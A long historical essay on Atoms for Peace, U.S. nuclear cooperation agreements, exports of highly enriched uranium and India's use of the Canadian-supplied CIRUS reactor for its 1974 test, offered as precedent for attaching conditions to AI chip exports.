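# Atoms for Peace and Nuclear Cooperation Agreements as Precedents for Conditional AI Exports

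## What the United States exported under Atoms for Peace, and on what terms

Under Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States supplied other countries with small nuclear reactors, fuel and training from the mid-1950s. Each recipient promised not to use the help for weapons work and accepted some form of inspection. The program set the pattern for the agreements that govern American nuclear exports today. Its seventy-year record also bears on the more general question of whether a government can export a powerful technology on the condition that the buyer uses it only as agreed. That question now arises again with artificial intelligence. Washington attaches conditions to some sales of advanced AI chips, and Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author note that some proposals for governing AI draw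 explicitly on Eisenhower's framework.

### Bomb material, AI chips and model weights

The nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium can split when a neutron strikes it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. A reactor holds the chain reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it multiply within a fraction of a second. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that keeps a chain reaction going, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

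Uranium becomes bomb material through enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90 percent. The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the separation effort needed to reach 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A country that wants it must then separate it chemically from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

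The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Research reactors are small, generate no electricity, and are used for science, training and producing medical isotopes. They can still help a country build nuclear weapons. Some run on HEU, which can be used in a bomb. Larger ones that run on natural uranium produce kilograms of plutonium, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in one of these. People who train on even a tiny reactor can later work on weapons.

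The corresponding AI goods are chips and models. AI chips are specialized processors, which developers link by the thousands in data centers to train and run AI models. Compute is the amount of computation available or used, and it depends on the number and speed of the chips and how long they run. Training produces model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, compared the two fields in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. The limiting factor for bombs is HEU and plutonium. Robichaud argued that for AI it is most likely compute, since outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters that training needs, but they cannot easily observe whether the owners use those clusters for good or ill. Hatz and the co-author add that definitions are also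 a difficulty, because AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade."

### From secrecy to the fuel bank

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, and largely barred it from sharing technical information with foreign governments. This policy gained little time. According to Robichaud's Asterisk essay, a 1949 American intelligence report estimated that the first Soviet bomb was likely in mid-1953 and possible in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within months of that report, and Britain followed in 1952.

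On December 8, 1953, Eisenhower acknowledged to the United Nations General Assembly that the American nuclear monopoly had ended several years earlier, and that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others" (*Atoms for Peace*, 1953, Eisenhower Library text). The speech was unusually frank for its time. It gave the number of American test explosions since 1945 (42) and described bombs 25 times as powerful as the first ones. Some of that frankness followed advice from a panel of State Department consultants, which had reported in January 1953. The lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describe the panel's call for more candor about nuclear weapons.

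Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. The governments "principally involved," including the Soviet Union, would give natural uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would store it, guard it against seizure, and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for countries short of power. Eisenhower expected these contributions to reduce the material available for weapons. He also expected that donors could start at once, with small amounts, because they would not first have to agree on a worldwide system of inspection, the issue on which earlier talks had stalled.

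The plan did not cap production, however, so a donor could deposit material and keep making more. The bank also never became the main supply channel. The agency did not exist until 1957, and by then the United States was already sending fuel abroad directly, under a separate agreement with each country.

*Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, a classified progress report on the National Security Council's policy NSC 5507/2, sets out in its headings the American objectives for sharing nuclear technology: maintaining American leadership, using that leadership to promote "Free World cohesion," speeding up atomic progress in friendly countries, gaining access to foreign ores, and preventing the diversion of materials. Preventing diversion comes last, though the order may not reflect priority.

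The United States also had a commercial motive. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, an official history by the agency that inherited the AEC's licensing work, describes an industry eager to establish a world market while it still led its Canadian and European competitors. The government helped by selling enriched fuel on subsidized terms. Rival designs ran on natural uranium, which many countries could find for themselves, but American reactors needed enriched fuel, which for many years had few suppliers other than the United States. American officials thought this dependence was good for both business and non-proliferation, since it kept customers inside the American inspection system. American light-water reactors (which use ordinary water and low-enriched fuel) eventually outsold foreign competitors by about two to one.

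Historians have identified other motives that officials publicized less. Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes the initiative as an attempt to legitimize nuclear development despite its risks, turn public attention away from the bomb, and shape the postwar order. John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats the peaceful atom as a way of winning "hearts and minds," which Washington had begun using in the late 1940s by distributing radioisotopes to friendly countries. These accounts are compatible with a sincere non-proliferation aim, but they imply that AEC officials had diplomatic and commercial reasons not to refuse requests or press recipients hard over inspections.

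### The terms of a research-reactor agreement

Congress supplied the legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required the AEC to promote peaceful uses at home and abroad while guarding against military diversion. Section 123 required an agreement with the recipient government before any significant exports. These agreements are still called 123 agreements, although Congress has since added required terms.

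The early agreements followed a template. The fuel clause in the American agreement with Israel of July 12, 1955 (*Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy*, United Nations Treaty Series) appears almost word for word in the Philippine agreement (reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library).

The fuel clause limited Israel to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at any time, in uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, plus whatever extra the AEC thought necessary while used fuel cooled or was in transit. At 20 percent enrichment, 6 kilograms of uranium-235 comes in 30 kilograms of uranium. That is enough for a small reactor but well short of a significant quantity, and a bomb would be impractical without further enrichment. The limits therefore gave protection even if the recipient was dishonest.

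The AEC leased the fuel and kept ownership of it. Israel had to return each fuel element when it wore out and could not alter its "form and content" before then. In practice, that clause prevented Israel from reprocessing the fuel and so from obtaining the plutonium inside. The agreement lasted five years unless the parties renewed it, and when it expired, Israel had to return all leased fuel to the United States at its own expense.

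A lease with Japan shows how this worked as a commercial arrangement. Under the *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1956), held in "The World and Japan" Database, Japan received about 10 kilograms of uranium at 19.5 to 20 percent, containing 2 kilograms of uranium-235, for a small research reactor at Tokai-mura. It paid a yearly use charge of 4 percent of the fuel's initial value. On return it also paid for whatever the reactor had consumed. If V₀ is the value at delivery, V₁ the value at return and t the number of years, then the charges for the fuel itself came to

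0.04 × V₀ × t + (V₀ − V₁).

Both values came from the same AEC price list, so only the quantity and enrichment of the uranium could change the result. An analyst chosen by both governments measured these after the return, and the bill would have included a charge for any missing uranium. This was a weak deterrent, since a government that wanted the material for a weapon would hardly mind the price, but it gave both sides a reason to keep careful records.

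In a broad peaceful-use pledge, Israel guaranteed that it would not use any transferred material or equipment for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for "any other military purposes." It also could not pass anything on to a third country unless the AEC agreed. This was an early form of what negotiators call a consent right, the supplier's power to approve or refuse what the recipient does with an export.

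Inspection was less extensive. Israel itself was responsible for maintaining safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It had to record the reactor's power levels and burn-up (how much of the fuel had fissioned) and report on them once a year. An analyst can use such figures to estimate how much uranium should remain and how much plutonium has formed. If the AEC asked, its representatives could observe the leased material and the reactor "from time to time." The agreement set no schedule of visits and no penalty for a breach. In practice, Washington's leverage over Israel was its ability to withhold the next delivery of fuel.

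The largest gap was that the pledge and the inspections covered only what the United States had supplied. A country could honor every clause while building a second reactor with another country's help. Israel built one at Dimona with French help, and by 1967 it had secretly made a bomb.

American inspectors initially did the inspections under bilateral agreements, but from 1963, beginning with Japan, the United States transferred this work to the IAEA through three-way agreements with the recipients. It also opened some of its own reactors to IAEA inspection, partly to show other governments that inspection was tolerable. When Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing in 1965 on proposed agreements, including a new one with Israel, the record included an AEC letter on the number of IAEA inspections at American facilities. Recipients could accept international inspectors more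 easily than American ones, but the transfer also meant that the United States no longer saw the evidence first-hand.

### Reactors, trainees and the Geneva conference

By 1957 thirty-three countries had signed cooperative agreements with the AEC, and American technical missions had visited fifty-eight. The signatories included Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan (then listed as China). In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, for countries in the program. According to the NRC history, the United States had made grants for 26 research reactors and given 19 other nations grants for equipment by the time the most generous funding ended in 1962.

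Power reactors came later than the speech implied. A progress report from around 1958, included in the State Department's documentary history, records that American firms dominated the foreign market for research reactors, but that no country had announced a new export sale of a power reactor during the period it covered. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss resisted pressure to develop a small power reactor for export, fearing damage to American prestige if a reactor in Spain, for example, blew up because its operators had too little training. A joint plan with Euratom, the nuclear community of six western European states, aimed for up to a million kilowatts of capacity by 1963 but had drawn only one proposal by early 1961.

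Training was cheaper than hardware and much in demand. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened an International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering on March 14, 1955. Its first 40 students came from 20 countries for a seven-month course in unclassified reactor theory and technology. By February 1957, 116 foreign students from 34 countries had graduated. Hundreds more attended other AEC-sponsored courses, and American laboratories set up "sister" programs with Turkey, Thailand, South Korea and Colombia.

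The United States exported material, equipment and knowledge, and it could enforce its conditions on some of these more easily than on others. Inspectors can weigh fuel, and its owner can take it back. A reactor stays in place, needs more fuel and is hard to hide, but the host keeps it if relations break down. Students who trained at Argonne took their knowledge home with them. The agreements restricted knowledge only by barring the communication of Restricted Data, the legal category for classified nuclear information. This protected information only as long as the AEC chose to keep it classified.

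In August 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released many technical secrets at the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented recently declassified work on reactor designs, fuel fabrication and measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium fission. The American delegation also brought a working research reactor, which Switzerland later bought.

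American chemists also described how to reprocess used fuel by dissolving it in acid and extracting the uranium and plutonium with an organic solvent, tributyl phosphate. This is the chemistry of the PUREX process, which became the standard method for both civilian and military plants. Reactor engineers had a civilian reason to want it, because they expected uranium to be scarce and planned to reuse plutonium as fuel. Enrichment technology stayed secret, so the uranium route to a bomb remained partly closed to outsiders, but any country with a chemical industry could study the last step of the plutonium route in published papers. A working plant also required heavy shielding, remote handling and practice, but the United States could not take back the information it had published.

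Krige connects the spread of reactor technology at the Geneva conference with scientists' appeals to internationalism. The open conference also gave each government scientific intelligence about how far the others had come. According to the NRC history, officials acknowledged by the early 1970s that the United States had declassified virtually all of the government's technical information on peaceful nuclear uses and that any nation could have it. When they asked allies for information in return, some refused or wanted payment.

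### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency Eisenhower proposed, the IAEA, came into being in 1957 without the bank of surrendered bomb material he had described in his speech. Its statute, which its members agreed in 1956, directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. The AEC had the same two duties at home and could enforce its rules. The IAEA lacked that power and depended on the consent of the states it inspected, many of which had joined for the assistance.

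Safeguards tended to dominate the agency's attention and budget, and developing countries complained that technical help came second. The arrangement also helped the United States by drawing in the Soviet Union, which nobody could count on at the start. The Soviets came to see the agency as serving their own interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Serious negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in 1965. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and took effect in March 1970.

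The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned the terms of Atoms for Peace into a general bargain. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to help others get them. All other members agreed never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards to verify this. In return, they were promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline.

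The NPT changed export control mainly by widening the scope of safeguards. Members without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whether they produced it themselves or imported it from any supplier. This closed the gap in the 1955 template, which did not cover a second reactor bought from another supplier. A state could still have more than it declared, as inspectors later discovered in Iraq.

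The treaty still had two weaknesses. First, countries could stay out, as Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa did, some of them with active weapons programs. France and China, already nuclear powers, also declined to join at first. Second, the treaty's "peaceful uses" were broad enough to include enrichment and reprocessing, so a member could build plants that make bomb material while still complying. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have involved disputes over where peaceful use ends and military use begins, and that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The nuclear negotiators lacked the clear technical boundary that people often assume they had when comparing nuclear technology with AI.

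### Highly enriched fuel and the effort to get it back

The United States soon relaxed the 20 percent enrichment limit on exported fuel. Scientists wanted higher enrichment because a core with 90 percent fuel can be smaller and can produce a denser stream of neutrons, which helps in testing materials and making isotopes. Agreements with Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands allowed up to 6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 90 percent for materials-testing reactors. Belgium got 8 kilograms, apparently as a political favor. The AEC then made highly enriched fuel available for research reactors more widely, with up to 8 kilograms of uranium-235 per core loading, if the recipient's agreement contained full controls against diversion. Three loads of that size hold 24 kilograms, almost one significant quantity. The United States now relied on promises, guards and accounts in place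 of the technical protection in the early agreements.

The United States kept poor records of the highly enriched uranium it exported. In 1982 GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in *Obstacles to U.S. Ability to Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* that the country had exported more than 16,000 kilograms since 1954, for research and test reactors in 43 countries. That is enough for about 640 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Most had gone to countries that nobody considered a proliferation risk, but GAO found the government's central tracking system incomplete and inaccurate. Ten years later Congress ordered federal agencies to find out where the material was. In 1993 they verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7 percent.

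GAO reviewed the subject again in 2011 and found that the problem was less the wording of the agreements than how they were used. Partners generally had to report their inventories if the United States asked, but the Department of Energy and the NRC had not asked systematically. They reconciled accounts annually with only five partners. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas* (2011) adds that American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 to check physical protection, and that the sites met international guidelines about half the time. GAO also identified 11 sites, together holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American HEU, that no team had visited in over 20 years. GAO recommended a proper inventory, which the agencies rejected as impractical and unwarranted.

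A January 2014 NRC staff report, summarized by the trade site Breaking Energy, had more success. It traced about 22,600 kilograms of exports to 35 countries since 1957 and could not definitively reconcile about 1,600 kilograms of them. Its total may be higher than GAO's partly because it includes HEU that reached countries indirectly. The unreconciled amount equals 64 significant quantities, though missing records are not evidence of theft. The staff attributed the discrepancy partly to records that foreign countries no longer had.

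Since 1978 the United States has also tried to remove the need for HEU by converting reactors to fuel enriched below 20 percent. Fuel at 20 percent must contain four and a half times as much uranium as fuel at 90 percent to hold the same amount of uranium-235, and operators cannot easily enlarge the core to fit it. Engineers therefore had to develop denser fuels and qualify them reactor by reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the program had converted 111 HEU research reactors and isotope plants, or verified that they had shut, by the end of September 2025. The department reported that the 111th was a research facility at Kyoto University.

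The companion effort brings the fuel back or disposes of it where it is. World Nuclear News' *Cooperative effort secures plutonium removal* gives a running total of nearly 7,270 kilograms of weapons-usable material, and k4i's *U.S. Removes All Enriched Uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 Reactor* gives a 2026 count of more than 7,350 kilograms since 1996. Both totals include plutonium, material of non-American origin, and material whose disposition abroad American officials only confirmed, so they don't show how much American HEU has been returned to the United States.

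Venezuela, one of the 33 early signatories, gave up its last HEU in 2026. Its RV-1 reactor was a 1960s product of Atoms for Peace (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). It had stood idle since the early 1990s with about 13.5 kilograms of uranium still on site. American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff packed the fuel into a cask and shipped it to South Carolina, which took a few months (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). The removal came four months after the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. Technical difficulty hardly explains why the fuel had stayed there for some three decades.

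Much more HEU will probably never return. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, about 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms in GAO's estimate were not eligible for the American recovery program in 2011. Over 10,000 kilograms of this was in fuel for special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and another 2,000 was elsewhere in the Euratom countries. The program had by then removed a little over 1,240 kilograms of the eligible material. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy plans to remove, or confirm the disposition of, another 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material, and to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute the HEU remaining there.

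## India: a bomb test with plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful use

On May 18, 1974, India exploded its first nuclear device underground and called the test peaceful. The device used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so American limits on enriched fuel made no difference. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both in return for a promise of peaceful use.

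### Two promises and no inspectors

Canada offered the reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development program for Asia. Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* summarizes the agreement of April 28, 1956. Canada would provide a reactor of the same type as NRX, its own research reactor, pay the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, and train the staff. India would provide the site and local labor. The two governments would settle the fuel supply before the reactor was ready. The agreement stated that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only.

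CIRUS could not run without heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which allows natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission authorized the sale of 10 tons and later approved another 11 tons for $616,000, or $28 a pound. Under the contract, which the State Department (1970) quoted to its embassy in New Delhi, India agreed to use the heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes." Some American documents date the contract to 1956 and others to 1960.

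Neither contract gave the supplier a right to inspect, and neither defined "peaceful." A Canadian diplomat later explained that his government had negotiated the reactor agreement before anyone stressed safeguards. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the United States had obtained record-keeping and visiting rights from Israel a year earlier. But those rights were attached to enriched fuel that the United States owned and leased. India could make its own fuel for CIRUS, so neither supplier could count on stopping the reactor by withholding deliveries.

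Canada tried to fix the omission when it negotiated the first fuel supply. In April 1960 Harry Williamson, of the Canadian Embassy in Washington, let an American official read a letter that Canada and India did not want publicized. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), Canada would provide up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, carry out "self-inspection" and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could request a joint audit, but the two sides would have to write the report together.

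The audit covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, this limit was impossible to apply because Indian fuel would be used in the same reactor and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel. India could instead set aside an equivalent amount of plutonium for sale to Canada, but Canada could buy only what India did not want to keep.

The American official told Williamson that, in his view, this meant the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson agreed off the record that Canada had made a mistake. The head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated the terms with Homi Bhabha, who led India's program, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew of them. Canadian officials also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with its own fuel, and that a failure would damage Canada's prestige. Canada could not easily threaten to withdraw because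 it had staked its reputation on the project.

Canada's government knew that inspections could miss diverted plutonium. Its envoy to the IAEA had sent the Americans a paper, Wershof's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958). The paper estimated that periodic audits with spot checks might miss diversions smaller than 5 to 10 percent of a reactor's plutonium, and that even resident inspectors might miss 2 to 3 percent. An NRX-type reactor made about 9 kilograms a year, so a country that secretly diverted 5 percent would need about 20 years to collect the 10 kilograms that the paper assumed for one weapon. The paper put more weight on the danger that a government would seize the material openly. No inspection system could prevent this, and the Canadians concluded that suppliers should refuse to supply any country whose good faith they seriously doubted.

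### Nine kilograms of plutonium a year

The output of CIRUS can be estimated from its power. One megawatt-day of heat comes from the fission of roughly one gram of uranium. In a reactor of this type, about 0.9 grams of plutonium form for each megawatt-day, provided the operators remove the fuel early. CIRUS had a rated heat output of 40 megawatts. If it ran 70 percent of the year, it made

40 MW × 365 days × 0.70 × 0.9 g per MW-day ≈ 9,200 g,

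or 9.2 kilograms a year, which is more than one significant quantity and close to the Canadian paper's figure.

The result depends heavily on how much the reactor ran. At 50 percent the same sum gives 6.6 kilograms, the low end of the range that Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2005. Canadian inspectors who visited in June 1968 put the maximum at 12 kilograms, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). That would take 333 days a year at full power. They were more troubled by the condition of the fuel, which had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium was weapons-grade. (Longer irradiation builds up plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design.)

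CIRUS probably made well under 9 kilograms of plutonium a year in its first decades. The reactor started up in 1960, and engineers raised its power only gradually. At 9.2 kilograms a year, it would have made about 240 kilograms by 1986, or 30 significant quantities. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related exports, estimated in 1986 that India had accumulated enough plutonium for 5 to 10 bombs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because India still had to reprocess the used fuel to extract the plutonium, and its reprocessing plant stopped operating for several years after 1972. Of the plutonium India had separated by then, 21.8 kilograms went into a small test reactor at Trombay and up to 8 kilograms into the 1974 device.

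India commissioned the reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964, according to RallyPoint's *Nuclear Weapons India Nuclear Forces*. In February of that year, ten years before the test, State Department analysts told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that within four to six months India would be able to produce weapons-grade plutonium free of any safeguards, Frontline reported.

India had considerable foreign help to draw on for the plant, though its officials described it as indigenous. The United States had declassified the basic chemistry in 1955, and Indian scientists studied at American nuclear laboratories, as Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2007) notes. India had also worked with France since 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* attributes that partnership partly to frustration with American secrecy, which obstructed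 research in both countries.

Paul Leventhal, who investigated nuclear exports for a Senate committee in the 1970s, went further in a 2005 talk, *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, saying that a secret consortium of American and European companies had supplied the plant. The talk does not name the companies or describe what they sold. Both descriptions may be partly true, since India could have built and run the plant itself with designs and components bought abroad. Either way, no supplier had obtained a right to approve or refuse the reprocessing of CIRUS fuel.

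### What counted as peaceful

The United States and Canada both anticipated the dispute over wording. Around the autumn of 1970, India stopped providing statistics on plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). On November 16, 1970, American officials gave India's atomic energy commission a written statement of their own position.

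The United States argued on technical grounds that no nuclear explosion could count as peaceful use, whatever its purpose. A nuclear explosive for digging a canal works in the same way as one for destroying a city, so developing the first was "tantamount" to developing the second, as the State Department put it. Indian officials based their reply on purpose. They said they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

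India's reading suited its interests, but it had some basis. The United States was studying nuclear explosives for excavation and for releasing natural gas, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty allowed only countries that already had nuclear weapons to carry out the explosions, but India had not joined it. Indian defenders of the test, whose case is preserved in the Ford Library, asked why India should not use the technology to develop its own gas, coal and minerals. The contracts of the 1950s did not settle whether peaceful use included nuclear explosions.

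A State Department record shows that in February 1972 American intelligence analysts predicted India would claim a "peaceful" device was consistent with its agreements. Two years of further warnings and estimates did not change American policy. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger gave proliferation a low priority, and the embassy in New Delhi thought outside pressure would have no effect. According to The Wire, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi overrode two of her closest advisers, who worried about the economic and political consequences of a test, because "India required such a demonstration." *The Imagined Arsenal* notes that historians still disagree about whether the test was part of a long-term weapons plan.

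On the day of the explosion, Schneider (1974) observed in a State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, the United States had a problem with the Indian government, which did not accept the American interpretation. Schneider had also checked Indian officials' public statements about nuclear explosives and found no deception.

Because the definition was missing, the suppliers could not point to an agreed breach. The United States also had a reason not to look for one, because it was also supplying enriched fuel for the Tarapur power station and wanted a fresh assurance that India would not use plutonium from there in explosives. In August 1974 an Atomic Energy Commission official argued, in a memo on the staff paper for NSSM 156, that there was a "compelling political need" to challenge India over CIRUS, but recommended waiting until the Tarapur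 talks were over.

The government gave Congress a less candid account. Leventhal recalled that an AEC official telephoned on the morning of the test to say that the United States had "absolutely nothing to do with it." When the Senate committee asked about the heavy water two years later, the State Department answered that the water had leaked away at 10 percent a year and was gone by the time India made the plutonium. At that rate, about 35 percent would have remained after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Canada told the committee that the rate was below 1 percent, which would have left more than 90 percent. Leventhal exaggerated when he called the American role secret. According to the AEC memo, it was widely known, and Canadian officials had mentioned it publicly several times since the test.

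The United States never settled whether India had violated the heavy-water contract. In 2006 Under Secretary of State Robert Joseph told senators that "a conclusive answer" on the question "has not been possible," according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. Later agreements addressed this by adding a few words. American law now requires recipients to guarantee that they will not use exports for any nuclear explosive device, and a later Indian agreement, published by the Government of India (2023), uses the phrase "peaceful and non-explosive purposes."

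### The suppliers tighten their rules

Canada cut off nuclear exports to India after the test, but the United States did not. India lost much of the foreign help on which its civilian program had depended. The Soviet Union replaced some of what Canada had withdrawn, so the cut-off punished India less than Canada intended. In 1976 the Soviets agreed to supply 200 tonnes of heavy water for a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan, according to a cable in the Ford Library. They insisted on IAEA safeguards, which brought inspections that CIRUS never had.

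India had made its bomb material in CIRUS, though Tarapur and the first Rajasthan reactor also produced plutonium. Unlike CIRUS, both were under IAEA safeguards. This is some evidence that inspections matter, although CIRUS had other advantages for making bomb material. It was older, and its operators could remove lightly used fuel without cutting the electricity supply.

A supplier that restricted its exports alone could expect a competitor to make the sale, so the main exporters began to coordinate. In 1974 a group of them issued a "trigger list" of items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, first known as the London Club, then set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. According to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, the CIA thought after the Indian test that ten more countries had the means and incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan,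 South Africa and North Korea went on to build them. Export controls helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did American and Soviet pressure on allies and the countries' own choices.

Under the trigger list, countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still run a second reactor without safeguards. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 closed this gap for American exports by requiring comprehensive safeguards in every recipient without recognized nuclear-weapon status. India lacked that status despite its test, because the treaty reserves it for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The act also gave Washington a say over each case of reprocessing and provided for exports to stop if a recipient tested a nuclear device. Leventhal, who helped with the legislation, believed it would not have existed without CIRUS. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made comprehensive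 safeguards a condition of export in 1992.

### Old promises and new conditions at Tarapur

Congress applied the new conditions to export licenses under agreements it had already approved, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). In India, the conditions affected fuel for the Tarapur power station, where American companies had built two reactors under a 1963 agreement. The reactors ran on low-enriched uranium. India had accepted safeguards on Tarapur and the first Rajasthan reactor, but not on all its nuclear facilities, so it no longer qualified for fuel after a grace period of about two years.

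India's government told the Rajya Sabha (1980), the upper house of its parliament, that the 1963 agreement obliged the United States to deliver fuel on time and barred India from running the reactors on any other fuel. India had the stronger case on the original text, since it had not promised comprehensive safeguards in 1963. The United States countered that India had changed the circumstances by exploding a device with material supplied under a peaceful-use promise, but Washington had never formally established that India had broken that promise.

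In May 1980, the NRC refused to license two fuel shipments. The 1978 act allowed the president to overrule such a refusal if the refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or national security, unless both houses of Congress objected within 60 days of session. President Jimmy Carter overruled the NRC in June, the same month as the Senate hearing published as *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980). The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes.

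Carter was reluctant to stop the fuel because India might then have declared the whole agreement void, and the United States could have lost control over the material it had already supplied. Tarapur held a growing stock of used American fuel containing plutonium, and India could have claimed the right to reprocess it without American consent. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the deliveries, with the safeguards still in place. This kept the power station running without requiring India to accept comprehensive safeguards, and it left the new American rule in place.

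### The exemption of 2005–2008

On July 18, 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India would divide its nuclear program into civil and military parts and put only the civil part under safeguards. India had tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, so the American government no longer expected it to disarm.

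The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006) sets out the administration's case for the deal. India would put nearly two-thirds of its current and planned thermal power reactors under permanent safeguards, along with all future civil reactors. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader access, and would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. The administration argued that this was a net gain because decades of isolation had brought India no closer to accepting such terms. The deal also had a strategic motive. A critic writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2006) described supporters who wanted India as an ally against China and thought it had too few nuclear weapons.

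The deal placed no limit on those weapons. Washington had tried and failed to curb India's production of bomb material. Eight Indian-built power reactors stayed on the military side, as did two fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. India called the breeders experimental and said it was not in a position to put them under safeguards. It also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor it built for itself would be civil or military.

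Rice's State Department assured the senators that nothing in the initiative would "directly" enhance India's military capability. Critics worried that it would do so indirectly. India had little uranium of its own, and importing fuel for its civil reactors would leave more of the domestic supply for making plutonium. Safeguards on the imported uranium would not detect this, because India would not be diverting any of it. The argument was sound in principle, but its importance depended on whether a uranium shortage was limiting India's weapons program.

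Leventhal argued instead that the United States should not sign a new agreement before India had met its obligations under the old ones. He wanted India to put CIRUS under safeguards, along with the plutonium it had already produced or an equal amount from Dhruva, a newer Indian-built reactor. India shut CIRUS down in 2010 instead. The Lokmat Times' *Congress shut down CIRUS reactor in 2010 under US pressure* reported that Indian critics blamed American pressure. The shutdown ended production at CIRUS but did not recover the plutonium already in India's weapons. Dhruva, rated at 100 megawatts, can make about 23 kilograms of plutonium a year by the same formula, so India kept most of its capacity to make plutonium in research reactors.

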